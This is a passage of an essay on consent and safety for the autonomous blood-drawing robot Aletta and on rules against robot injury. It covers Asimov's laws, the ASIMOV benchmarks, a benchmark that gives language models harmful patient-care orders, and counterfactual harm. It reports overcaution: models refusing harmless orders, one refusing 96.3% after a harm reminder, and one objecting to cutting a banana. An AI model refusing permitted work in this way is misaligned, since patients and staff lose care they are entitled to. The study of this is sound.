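*Montgomery* supports disclosure because a phlebotomist is a reasonable alternative to the robot, and patients can't compare the two without knowing how they differ. Some patients also care about automation itself. Thijs van Holten, who led the research at one of the Dutch hospitals, told Bristow that the few dissatisfied patients generally objected to robots replacing people rather than to the procedure. This objection isn't about a medical risk, so *Montgomery* may not require anyone to discuss it, but a clinic that knows about it has little excuse for hiding that a robot is replacing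 a person.

The main argument against disclosure is that doctors don't normally list their tools. The legal scholar Glenn Cohen argued in the *Georgetown Law Journal* in 2020 that US doctors would generally not be liable for failing to mention that AI had helped them form a recommendation. That argument applies poorly to a needle, because a doctor can reject a bad recommendation before it affects the patient, whereas Aletta's supervisor may be looking at another machine when the needle goes in.

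Patients learn little about a robot's risk from being told it is autonomous. In ROBODOC's hip replacement trial, patients operated on by the robot dislocated the new joint much more often than patients operated on by hand. Someone choosing between the two needed to know the dislocation rates more than the robot's level of autonomy.

Disclosure also takes time. The Mayo Clinic's main outpatient blood-collection center sees about 1,000 patients a day, according to Albert, so one extra minute with each would take nearly 17 hours of staff time daily. An animation in the waiting room could give patients most of the information, as long as someone is available to answer questions.

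The case for telling patients about a robot's autonomy is strongest where that autonomy changes something they might act on. For Aletta, a clinic could say that the machine will choose the vein and insert the needle, that the supervisor may be watching two other machines, that a person can do the draw instead, and how to stop it. Surgical patients need to be told more, because they can't watch under anesthetic and because "robotic knee replacement" covers both robots that cut by themselves and robots that a surgeon guides. They should also be told what happens if the robot stops, and they need to agree to manual surgery too, because surgeons sometimes abandon a bone-milling robot and finish by hand.

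### The choice of a person

Luuk Giesen, Vitestro's chief medical officer, said on the Clinical Chemistry Podcast that patients "should always be given a choice" between the robot and a phlebotomist. Earlier statements were less definite. Giesen told Bristow in 2025 that the company wanted to offer the choice "at this stage", which was one reason it was starting with busy sites. Skipr's *OLVG Lab laat in 2024 robot bloed prikken* reports that patients at the Dutch laboratory OLVG would keep the choice for the time being.

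Patients can also have a choice that is hard to use. Gregory Retzinger, of Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago, told Albert that patients there could wait for a human or have an available machine draw their blood at once. Retzinger hopes the shorter wait will encourage people to join the hospital's study. Offering a faster service isn't coercion, but if a hospital employed so few phlebotomists that the wait for a human grew to two hours, a patient who had to get back to work would have little real choice.

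The Dutch results give a rough idea of how many phlebotomists a clinic would have to keep. After using the robot, 18% of surveyed patients said they would prefer a person next time, as epocrates reports. Suppose those patients all get a person, and that the robot fails to get blood at the first stick from 11.5% of the rest, the rate among everyone screened in the trial. The share needing a phlebotomist is then

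0.18 + 0.82 × 0.115 ≈ 0.27.

At a site with 100 patients a day, that is about 27 people. One phlebotomist could draw blood from all of them, but patients would lose the choice whenever that phlebotomist was off sick.

The true share is probably higher, because the 18% leaves out people who had declined to try the robot. Giesen said that staff randomly called in patients who had come for a test and that the large majority agreed, but he gave no figure for the Dutch sites. JUCM's *Blood Drawing Robot Rarely Misses. Patients Seem To Like It* reports that 46.8% preferred the robot and 34.9% had no preference. Vitestro adds these together to get 82%, but grouping those with no preference with the 18% instead gives 53% who did not prefer the robot.

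In the United States, 86% of 78 Mayo Clinic outpatients said they would accept a robotic draw, with sampling error alone giving a range of roughly 76% to 92%. Albert had earlier reported 93% of 86 outpatients, possibly from the same study, but that figure included people who were neutral. The Mayo study did not involve inserting a needle, so participants were predicting their own reaction. In *Aletta brings autonomous robotics into routine blood collection*, Shroff (2026) treats patient acceptance as unknown and points out that people comfortable with an algorithm reading a scan may not want a robot to insert a needle.

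These figures are useful for planning, but clinics still need to ask each patient. The 18% who would choose differently next time had all agreed to the robot that day, so a clinic shouldn't treat consent at one visit as permanent. Some patients change their minds even sooner. Wang and colleagues recorded that 1.2% of the patients in Shanghai who had said they were willing to use MagicNurse then withdrew.

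Asking patients for consent takes up some of the labor that the robot is supposed to save. Brooke Katzman, who is to lead the American trial, expects to need one supervisor per robot rather than one for every three, and cites the need to obtain consent as a reason the trial may not reflect normal use. Consent to research takes longer than consent to ordinary care, so obtaining it should take less labor in a working clinic.

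### Stopping with the needle in

Before the puncture, the patient can simply take their arm away unharmed. Once the needle is in, withdrawing consent ends the permission to take blood, but a person or machine still has to remove the needle and press on the puncture site. A stop button that only froze the robot would leave the needle in the patient's arm. It would be better to stop the draw, release the tourniquet, withdraw the needle, apply pressure and call the supervisor.

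The FDA's announcement describes Aletta's automatic stops but doesn't mention a stop button for patients. The evidence for the button comes from Mesko, who put questions to Vitestro but doesn't explain what the robot does with the needle after someone presses the button. If the needle stays in the arm after an automatic detachment, the supervisor has to remove it by hand, possibly while dealing with another patient.

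Stopping because of pain may not be rare. In *Novel Method for Routine Ultrasound-Guided Serum Collection for Biomarker Analysis*, two researchers took samples with a needle around the knee. Four of their 32 participants asked them to stop because of pain, two during the first attempt, one during the second and one during the third. Knee sampling probably hurts more than a blood draw, but the result suggests that consent at the start isn't enough when a procedure may take several attempts.

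After a failed draw, phlebotomists normally ask before trying again. The trial's registration, *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing (ADOPT)*, allowed for a second robotic draw in the last phase if the first failed. A second puncture is a new injury, and a patient who accepted the first from a robot may reasonably want a person to do the second. The robot should therefore need the patient's consent again before it continues.

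### Movement and refusal

Aletta's movement sensors protect against a torn vein. They also detect some refusals, because people who want a needle out often pull away. But a patient can move without meaning to refuse, or refuse while holding still.

| | Patient wants the draw to continue | Patient wants it to stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm moves** | A cough, a tremor or a flinch | Pulling away |
| **Arm stays still** | An ordinary draw | Saying "stop", freezing in fear, or someone else holding the arm |

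Most movement probably isn't refusal. In Shanghai, nervous patients' movements spoiled about 1.4% of draws. Suppose that one patient in 500 wants to stop partway through, that half of those pull their arm away, and that 1.4% of everyone else moves for other reasons. The chance that a moving patient is refusing is then about

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.014) ≈ 0.07.

On these partly invented numbers, 14 out of 15 stops for movement would interrupt someone who was happy to continue, and the sensor would still miss half the refusals. It makes sense for the robot to stop at any large movement anyway and let the supervisor ask what is wrong, but it would be a mistake to treat a still arm as continuing consent.

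The Court of Appeals of New York noted in *Schloendorff* that a patient's "struggles or outcries" might alert hospital staff to a refusal. A motion sensor can detect a struggle but not an outcry, and it would have detected nothing in Schloendorff's case because she was motionless under ether when the surgeon cut.

A microphone that detected the word "stop" would catch more refusals, though it could miss a quiet voice or another language. For now, the supervisor is best able to notice a refusal. Giesen describes the supervisor's job as comforting and reassuring patients, supporting the use of the technology and monitoring. Reassurance can become persuasion when a patient says they don't want to continue, so the supervisor should stop the robot first and talk afterward.

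Some patients might not be able to press the stop button. The trial excluded paralyzed arms, but people with one paralyzed arm could take part using the other. A stroke patient might then have their good arm in the robot and only the paralyzed one free to reach for the button.

### Dementia, children and fear of needles

The trial excluded people who lacked capacity or could not follow instructions because of a mental disability. Its entry in a Dutch research register, Onderzoek met Mensen's *Autonomous Blood Drawing*, also excludes pregnant women, breast-feeding women and anyone whose physical impairment prevented them from using the device correctly. The entry lists the burden on participants as one or two punctures and 5 to 20 minutes of their time.

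These exclusions don't show that the robot would be dangerous for the people left out. In most phases the robotic draw was in addition to the patient's ordinary one, so participants accepted a puncture they didn't need. Researchers have good reason not to ask that of someone who can't understand the request. Pregnant women can consent, and they have many blood tests, but the trial provides no evidence about them either.

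Dementia doesn't by itself remove the capacity to consent to a blood draw. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, capacity depends on whether a person can understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision, and communicate a choice. Many people with early dementia can do this for a simple blood test. Some will agree but forget a minute later why their arm is in a machine. A phlebotomist can explain the reason again, but a screen that repeats how to place the arm won't help them much.

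The FDA's announcement does not mention patients' capacity to consent, so clinics will have to decide who is suitable for the robot. Shroff says this is one of the questions they still need to answer. When someone else has to decide for a patient who lacks capacity, having a familiar person insert the needle will usually be kinder than using a robot.

A parent can consent to a blood draw for a young child but can't make the child keep still. The trial admitted people from the age of 16, the FDA authorized Aletta only for adults, and van Holten told Bristow that it isn't suitable for young children. When a phlebotomist draws a toddler's blood, an adult often holds the arm. Holding the arm during a robot's blood draw would suppress the movement that is supposed to trigger the robot's safety stop, and the child may not be able to use a button to stop it.

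Adults who fear needles usually have the capacity to consent or refuse, and some may prefer the robot. Aletta hides the needle and the tubes. Of the 60 people with successful robotic draws in the trial at Zoucheng, China, 14 said the robot's main advantage was avoiding the sight of needles and blood, and 17 said its main drawback was the lack of human communication. Metro South Health's *Phlebotomy team putting patients at ease* describes an Australian phlebotomist who slows down, explains each step and lets nervous patients hold a tube.

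Hiding the needle also removes the cue that it is about to go in, and with it the patient's last chance to refuse. An announcement would replace the cue, but not everyone wants one. In the San Francisco AIDS Foundation's *Nervous of blood draws for your sexual health appointments*, the writer tells staff not to count down because it makes the anxiety worse. Setting such terms doesn't reduce the writer's pain, but the draw no longer feels like "something that is being done to me". A robot could let each patient choose whether to be warned, and pressing the start button might give some patients the same sense of control.

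Severe fear can occasionally take away a patient's legal capacity to decide. In *Re MB* (1997), a pregnant woman agreed to a caesarean but panicked and refused the anesthetic because she feared needles. England's Court of Appeal held that the fear had temporarily made her unable to decide, and that doctors could lawfully proceed. Her baby was at risk, and a court had heard evidence about her state of mind. A supervisor at a blood-drawing robot faces no such emergency and has no judge to consult. If a frightened patient says no, the supervisor should make sure the needle is withdrawn and offer another appointment, with a person drawing the blood if the patient prefers.

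## Robot rules that forbid injury

A supervisor can hear a patient say no and stop the machine. Engineers have tried writing rules for robots that work with less supervision. The best-known rule of this kind comes from fiction and forbids any injury.

### Asimov's First Law

Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround" set out three laws for robots. Under the first, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm.

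The two halves of the First Law conflict when a patient needs a blood draw from a robot. Suppose a doctor must know a patient's potassium level before giving a drug that might otherwise stop the heart, and only a robot is available to take the sample. The robot injures the patient if it inserts the needle and allows the patient to come to harm if it doesn't. The law doesn't rank its two halves, and an order from the doctor can't resolve the conflict, because the First Law overrides the Second, which requires robots to obey people.

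A blood-drawing robot that obeys the First Law faces no conflict when a phlebotomist is free, since it can decline and the patient still gets the test. But it would have to decline every time, so it would be useless in those cases. When no phlebotomist is free, it could neither draw the blood nor decline without breaking the First Law.

One could read "injure" as "make worse off", which would permit a puncture that helps the patient. But the robot would then have to predict whether the patient will be worse off, which is much harder than detecting that a needle has gone through skin.

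### Reben's finger-pricking machine

In 2016 Alexander Reben, an artist and roboticist in Berkeley, California, presented a machine designed to break the First Law. According to Digital Trends' *An artist built a robot that stabs humans*, it consists of an arm with a lancet (a small needle), sensors that detect a body part, and a simple program that unpredictably chooses whether to strike. NDTV's *This robot chose to injure the man who built it* reported that it had pricked about half a dozen people.

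Reben called the machine "a piece of tangible philosophy". In a statement about the work, *The First Law*, Reben contrasted it with a land mine, which always goes off, and a drone, for which a person makes the decisions. This robot sometimes leaves people unhurt, and even its maker can't predict when. Reben argued that such machines now exist and people have to confront them.

The bone-milling robot ROBODOC and the hair-transplant robot ARTAS had already been cutting patients for years, so it is hard to accept Reben's description of his robot as the first to break the law autonomously and intentionally. His robot's unpredictability also seems less important than he suggests, because a mine with an unreliable fuse also injures some people and not others without making a decision.

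More unusually, the injury from Reben's machine has no medical or cosmetic use. The wound is much like the one people with diabetes make when they prick their fingers with lancets to test their blood sugar. Reben's visitors did at least choose to put a finger under the machine's arm, which is something like consent.

### Rules in plain English

Engineers once couldn't use Asimov's laws because nobody knew how to make a program follow a rule written in English. An engineer can now put a list of rules at the start of the instructions for a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, and have the model check each proposed action against the list. Researchers call such a list a constitution.

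*AutoRT* (2024), an early example from Google DeepMind, describes a system in which a language model suggested tasks for more than 20 robots in several buildings, to collect training data. The system's hand-written rules forbade tasks that involved people, other living things, or sharp objects such as knives.

A blood draw breaks both of those rules, however useful it is. This strictness was a strength for AutoRT's robots, because the model only had to detect a person or a blade, not assess harm, and none of the robots' tasks required a person or a blade.

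### The ASIMOV benchmark

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had a language model write rules for robots. They also built the ASIMOV benchmark to compare sets of rules.

The injury part of the test starts from 338,265 cases that US emergency departments recorded in 2023, such as a 32-year-old who stepped on a nail. A language model turned these into short scenes, usually told by the person at risk, and added actions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one scene, a man is slicing carrots and the proposed action is forgetting the slicer's guard. The model under test labels each action as undesirable or not, and its score is the share of labels that match people's judgments.

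On the injury questions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched people's answers 89.7% of the time without rules, 87.6% with Asimov's Three Laws and 94.7% with the best generated list. People had labeled only 163 actions in that test set, so the five-point gain over no rules is about eight answers.

The table shows Gemini's results on the whole benchmark, which also includes pictures and ethical dilemmas. For the last column, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still obey its rules.

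| Rules | Normal agreement with people | Agreement with good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Hippocratic Oath | 85.6% | 58.1% |
| Best generated list | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The rules make little difference in the normal test. Even "Do no harm" alone scored 86.3%, and the researchers suspect that such results reflect the model's own common sense. Rules help much more when that common sense is compromised, but the best list has about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel.

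A language model amends the rules by imagining a case in which a rule gives a bad result, then rewriting the rule to handle it. In an example from Sermanet and colleagues, a robot refuses to perform life-saving surgery because the First Law forbids injury. The amended law tells the robot to minimize harm, so it can operate. The Three Laws scored lower after amendment, even though this change looks like an improvement. Permitting surgery can raise a rule's score only if the test includes cases where surgery is the right answer.

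None of the sample questions in the paper involves a medical procedure that injures someone or an injury that someone has agreed to, probably because the source material comes from emergency departments, which mostly record injuries that people wanted to avoid. The full collection has about three million instructions and may include exceptions. The amendment process also adds new dilemmas to the benchmark. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists healthcare among its settings.

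The researchers already have a method that could fill the gap. They make injury questions harder by asking a model to add a fact that reverses the right answer. One could start with the instruction "push a needle into the man's arm", which is undesirable. Adding that he has come for a blood test makes it desirable, and adding that he has just changed his mind makes it undesirable again.

One list of generated rules requires the robot to obtain consent before any action and to avoid actions that could cause "harm, distress, or confusion". Drawing blood from a patient who hates needles but wants the test breaks the second rule, even though the patient consents. In a live demonstration, a model with a generated constitution objected to cutting a banana because it was fragile, so such a model might also object to puncturing a vein.

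### Newer tests

The second version of the benchmark comes closer to representing a useful injury. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) adds 287 videos, 164 images and 319 new text scenarios based on emergency-department reports. For each text scenario, the model names the most likely injury and its severity, then judges how an action would change the risk and how severe the most likely injury would be afterward.

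A needed blood draw would fit this format, because the danger might be severe before the action and minor after it. But models did worst on questions about the effect of the action, where the top score was 74%, and the severity afterward, where it was 66%. By comparison, three leading models of the time averaged 92.3% on naming the injury. The format also has no question about whether the person agreed.

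Google's latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Parada announced it in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (July 2026), along with a model that stops a robot if someone comes too close. This rule is sensible for a humanoid carrying boxes, but a blood-drawing robot that followed it could never reach the patient.

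*Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a household test from November, defines harm as a physical state in a simulator, such as two bodies touching or a tool tip inside an electrical outlet. This definition makes scoring precise. A similar program could easily detect a needle in a vein, but it would need other facts to distinguish a blood draw from an assault. A robot that does nothing never causes harm in this test, so the test omits the second half of Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot from allowing harm through inaction.

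### Language models in charge of medical robots

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 language models, each controlling a simulated robot in a patient's room. Each model received 270 harmful orders, such as to push a patient out of bed or give one patient another's medication. Another language model judged whether the responses violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles. On average, 54.4% did, and the rate for individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. Newer models tended to do better, while extra training on medical text gave no significant benefit.

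The researchers also rewrote every order as a harmless one, to catch models that refuse everything. On average, models refused 11.9% of these. The Claude family had the lowest violation rates, but its safer models tended to refuse more harmless orders, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third.

A general warning against harm can make a model refuse far more harmless orders. When the researchers added a reminder to be responsible and avoid harmful content, MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, went from refusing 7% of harmless orders to refusing 96.3%. Average violations among the 17 least safe models fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%.

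None of the nine sample orders involves a needle or an injury that a patient has accepted. A blood draw would be hard to classify in this test because it injures the patient but is not a harmful order. A sample order to immediately increase the oxygen from a life-support machine is similarly hard to classify. It counts as harmful because nobody has authorized it, but the same order from an authorized doctor could save the patient. Orders in that category were among the hardest for models to refuse.

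### Three repairs

The simplest change to the First Law is an exception that lets a robot injure someone only as part of medical care. This permits blood draws but doesn't limit how much the robot may injure the patient. A robot that has missed a vein nine times could try a tenth time, because it would still be providing medical care. The law would also still forbid drawing blood to settle a paternity dispute, because that isn't medical care.

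If a rule against injury made an exception for consent, a patient could end repeated attempts to draw blood by withdrawing consent. But the exception would also let a robot take blood from a severely anemic man who understood the danger and insisted on donating for his sister. The robot should refuse, because losing half a liter could make him seriously ill. The rule would also be too strict when an unconscious patient needs an urgent blood test and can't agree to it.

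The remaining fix is to ban only net harm, so that a robot may injure people if it doesn't leave them worse off overall. This rules out the anemic man's donation and permits the unconscious patient's test, but it also permits a robot to take blood by force from a competent patient who has refused a useful test. If the test finds a treatable cancer, the patient may well end up better off, but the robot has still wronged them. The rule also forbids ordinary blood donation unless the donor's satisfaction counts as a benefit, because a healthy donor gets a hole in the arm and usually no medical benefit.

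Combining the repairs works better. A rule could require both consent and no net harm, except in emergencies. That handles the forced test, the anemic man and the unconscious patient, but it still forbids ordinary donation, so donors need another exception. English law has built up its list of permitted injuries in much the same way. A robot that only draws blood from patients can manage with a few of these exceptions, but a general-purpose robot might need the whole list.

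### The doctrine of double effect

All three repairs treat the needle hole and the bruise around it alike, while an older idea in ethics separates them. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as a side effect of doing good, even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas and gives a version from 1949 with four conditions:

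1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The third condition of the doctrine of double effect is that the bad effect must not be the means to the good one. The bruise from a blood draw meets this condition because it is only a side effect, but the puncture does not, because the blood is drawn through it. If the puncture counts as a bad effect, the doctrine does not permit it.

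A needle's tip can't get into a vein without making a hole, so it is hard to claim that the designers intend only to get the tip into the vein and that the hole is a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. If such a claim were acceptable, someone who stabbed a rival could say that they intended only to move the knife and that the wound was a side effect.

To teach a robot the difference between means and side effects, engineers would also need reliable examples. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. If people labeled injuries as intended or unintended for a training set, some labels would reflect their disapproval rather than whether the injury was part of the plan.

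Failing the doctrine's test doesn't make the puncture wrong. Surgeons amputate limbs to save lives, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a permissible case of harming as a means. The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a less absolute version of the doctrine, in which harm that comes from deliberately making someone part of a plan needs a larger benefit to justify it than harm that is a side effect. A useful blood test easily provides that benefit.

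A more direct reply is that the relevant harm is harm to the person overall. A patient who needs the test is better off with the puncture and the result than with neither, so the puncture is an injury but not a harm, and double effect isn't needed to justify it. The doctrine's standard examples involve harming some people to benefit others, as when a bomber kills civilians to weaken an enemy's resolve, whereas a blood draw injures and benefits the same patient.

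This reply is convincing for ordinary patients. It doesn't cover donors, who are injured to help someone else recover, so injuring them has to be justified mostly by their consent. Like the ban on net harm, it also gives no reason to respect a refusal. And it depends on what the robot's work is compared with, since a clumsy robotic draw can leave a patient better off than no draw but worse off than a careful draw by a phlebotomist.

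## Measuring harm against what would otherwise have happened

Calling someone worse off requires a point of comparison. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) bases its formula for harm on a definition common in philosophy, under which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it.

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Both have an 80% survival rate, so a machine that compares only survival rates can't choose between them. According to the paper, doctors would choose treatment 1 because it never kills anyone. Half of the people who die from treatment 2 would have recovered without it.

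### The formula

Suppose a machine takes action a, where x describes the patient and the situation beforehand and y is the outcome. The utility U is a number for how good the result is by the patient's own preferences. The default action ā is the alternative against which one measures harm, such as no treatment. The harm is then

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

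The sum runs over y*, the outcomes that the default action could have produced. P is the probability that the default would have given this same patient outcome y*, given what actually happened. The other factor is the shortfall, which is how much better off the patient would have been, or zero if they would have been no better off.

Let survival be worth 1 and death 0. If a patient dies after treatment 1, the treatment had no effect, so the chance that the patient would have survived untreated is 0. If a patient dies from treatment 2, that chance is 0.5. One patient in five dies under each treatment, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0 = 0 for treatment 1 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for treatment 2.

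Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. The difference is 0.3 for both, so a machine that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between them. It will always accept more harm for an equal increase in benefit.

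To make the machine more careful, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from the utility:

V = U − λh.

The weight λ is the machine's harm aversion. At λ = 0, the machine maximizes ordinary expected utility. At λ = 10, it accepts one more unit of expected harm only if it expects at least 11 more units of benefit. At any λ above zero, the machine favors treatment 1.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary risk aversion, which penalizes variation in outcomes whatever causes it. In another example from the same paper, Alice has an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a certain $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. An assistant that penalizes variance never adds the $10. It multiplies the investment if its risk aversion is low and cancels it if its risk aversion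 is high, because it penalizes the market's fluctuations as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant adds the $10 once λ exceeds about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, so a small λ does not guarantee caution.

### A blood draw compared with no draw

An example with invented values shows how λ affects a robot's decisions. A blood sample is worth 10 to the patient, a needle stick has a value of −1, and the robot gets blood with probability p. Not drawing blood is therefore worth 0, a successful draw 9, and a failed draw −1. If the default is not to draw blood, a successful draw causes no harm, even though the needle makes a hole, and a failed draw causes a harm of 1.

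The expected utility of trying is 10p − 1 and the expected harm is 1 − p. The robot should therefore puncture if

10p − 1 − λ(1 − p) ≥ 0, which means p ≥ (1 + λ) / (10 + λ).

The threshold for the chance of getting a sample is 0.10 for λ = 0, 0.55 for λ = 10 and about 0.92 for λ = 100. A robot with no harm aversion (λ = 0) would accept up to nine failed punctures, on average, for each sample. At λ = 100, it would turn away anyone with more than about a one in twelve chance of a failed puncture.

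With these values, a draw with a 94.5% chance of success, Aletta's rate in its Dutch trial, would be worth attempting for any λ up to about 154. But the rule applies to each arm separately, and some arms can have much worse odds than the average. If the robot had only an even chance of success with the people it turned away, it should have punctured all of them at λ = 0 and none at λ = 10.

A robot can also use the formula to decide when to give up, but the result depends on whether it measures harm over a whole visit or at each attempt. Suppose the robot misses three times and gets blood on the fourth try. Over the whole visit, the patient gains 10 from the draw and loses 4 from the four needle sticks. That leaves the patient 6 better off than with no draw, so there is no harm. If the robot instead compares each attempt with stopping, the three misses cause 3 units of harm.

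Richens and colleagues' version for sequences of decisions subtracts the penalty at every step, as the second calculation does. That seems better suited to needles, because otherwise the benefit of getting the sample would offset up to nine misses. At λ = 10, a robot whose chance of success only falls with each miss should stop once that chance drops below 0.55.

### A phlebotomist as the default

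Most patients whom a robot turns away see a phlebotomist instead, so comparing the robot with no draw at all sets a low standard. Suppose the default is a phlebotomist, and that the phlebotomist and the robot each succeed with 95% of patients. If a successful draw has a utility of 9 and a failed one −1, the expected utility is 8.5 either way. Measured against this default, the robot causes harm only if it fails with a patient with whom the phlebotomist would have succeeded. That patient ends up at −1 instead of 9, a shortfall of 10.

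| Patients with whom the robot fails | Samples lost per 1,000 patients that the phlebotomist would have got | Expected harm | Robot's score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ones with whom the phlebotomist would fail | 0 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Unrelated to the phlebotomist's failures | 47.5 | 0.475 | 3.75 |
| Only ones with whom the phlebotomist would succeed | 50 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The phlebotomist scores 8.5 in every row. The expected harm can't exceed 0.5, because the robot fails with only 5% of patients and each failure counts as a harm of at most 10. We can't tell from success rates alone which row is true, since the robot and the phlebotomist both succeed with 95% of patients in every row.

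Blood draws probably fall somewhere between the first two rows. Some veins are hard for anyone, but other failures come from a badly timed twitch or from a weakness that the robot and the person drawing blood don't share. Hip surgery may be closer to the last row. Hand tools sometimes split the thigh bone and ROBODOC may have torn tendons, and there is little reason to expect both injuries in the same patients.

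The default also has an advantage. If failures are unrelated and λ = 10, a robot has to succeed with about 99.5% of patients to match the score of a phlebotomist who succeeds with 95%. If the designers had made the robot the default, the phlebotomist would need about 99.5% to match a robot that succeeds with 95%. A high λ therefore favors whatever the hospital already does, which is sensible while a robot is new but hard to justify once both methods have a long record.

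### Why records of outcomes are not enough

In most machine-learning objectives, the score depends on the patient's situation, the action and the outcome, but not on what would have happened otherwise. The machine learns to choose actions with a high average score. Richens and colleagues prove that any such objective can lead to needlessly harmful choices after conditions change. They call an action strictly harmful if another is at least as good for the person on average and causes less expected harm.

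The proof is easier to follow with a blood draw. Suppose a robot can insert the needle quickly or slowly, and the default is again the phlebotomist. All three succeed with 95% of patients. At hospital A, the quick method fails only with patients the phlebotomist would also have failed with, while the slow method's failures are independent of the phlebotomist's. If each failure where the phlebotomist would have succeeded counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm per patient is 0 for the quick method and 0.0475 for the slow one. At hospital B, the two methods' failure patterns are swapped, and so are their expected harms.

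Both hospitals' records show a 95% success rate for each method, so an objective that depends only on those records ranks the two methods the same way at both hospitals. The robot then makes the more harmful choice at hospital B if the objective favors the quick method, or at hospital A if it favors the slow one. If the methods' scores are tied, the robot could choose the more harmful method at either hospital.

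Feedback from people doesn't solve this. Supervisors at hospital A might notice that the slow method fails with easy veins and give it lower scores. The robot would then behave well there but cause needless harm at hospital B. Retraining it on hospital B's records wouldn't help, because those records are no different from hospital A's.

The theorem covers any objective of this kind, as long as the outcome matters enough to the person. For any two of the three actions involved (the default and two others), the best result of each must be better than the worst result of the other. Blood draws meet this condition because a successful quick draw is better than a failed slow one, and a successful slow draw is better than a failed quick one. The condition would fail only for someone who cared so much about the method that they preferred a failed draw by one method to a successful draw by the other.

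The result shows that a harmful change in conditions exists, but not that one is likely, and the extra harm could be tiny. Richens and colleagues also prove that a machine maximizing U − λh never takes a strictly harmful action for any λ above zero. But that proof assumes that the machine calculates h correctly for the place where it is working. To do so after moving from hospital A to hospital B, a robot would need to know that the pattern of failures had reversed, and it couldn't learn this from the success rates or from its counterfactual objective.

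### A drug dose with less harm

Richens and colleagues tested their objective on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a published model, based on a meta-analysis of randomized trials, that predicts how much patients' symptoms improve at each daily dose. Utility is the improvement in symptoms and doesn't include side effects. The default is a dose of zero, so a patient counts as harmed if their symptoms would have improved more without the drug.

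The dose with the largest average improvement is 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Near 19.3 mg, a slightly larger dose adds very little improvement but a lot of harm. A doctor could halve the expected harm by giving up 0.2% of the improvement, or reduce it by 90% by giving up 2%.

That 90% is a large share of a very small number. At 19.3 mg, the model's published parameters imply an average improvement of about 10.4 points on the symptom scale and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. The benefit is about 2,000 times the harm, so even a λ of 100 changes the dose by only 2 mg.

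The harm figure also depends on assumptions about individual patients that the trials can't confirm. The model treats a patient's other ups and downs as the same at every dose, so they cancel out of the comparison. Nobody can check this directly, because no patient takes two doses at once. The variation in a meta-analysis also usually describes differences between trials rather than between patients. The example demonstrates the method well, but it doesn't amount to evidence about how often aripiprazole makes people worse.

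### What designers still have to supply

Under this measure, a puncture that leaves the patient better off than the default is not a harm. A blood-drawing robot therefore needs no special exception for medical care, though it would under Asimov's First Law. For this to work, designers must give the robot utilities, a default and a causal model of how each action leads to its outcomes.

The utilities have a large effect on the answer. If a needle stick still costs 1, the lowest acceptable chance of success depends on the value of the sample as follows, with no draw as the default:

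| | Sample worth 2 | Sample worth 10 | Sample worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| λ = 10 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| λ = 100 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

An urgent potassium test could justify trying a vein that would be unacceptable for a routine check. Aletta's conditions for puncturing concern the vein and apparently not the purpose of the test. A robot using these utilities would need information on why the doctor ordered the test and how much the patient minds needles. Someone also has to choose λ, because the formula does not determine it.

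Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default either, but they note that people usually have one in mind when they talk about harm. If a doctor has a duty to give treatment 1 and gives nothing, the natural comparison is with treatment 1, and the expected harm is 0.3. For a passerby who has no such duty and gives nothing, the natural comparison is with no treatment, so the harm is zero. Choosing a default therefore requires a judgment about what the machine owes the person. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action.

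A poor choice of default can hide harm, because any action causes zero harm compared with itself. If the default is no draw, a robot's refusal to draw blood counts as harmless even when the patient urgently needs the test. If the default is a draw by the phlebotomist in the example above, a refusal that leaves the patient without a test has an expected harm of 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. For an unnecessary repeat test, though, the right default is no draw, so a successful draw has a harm of 1 instead of zero.

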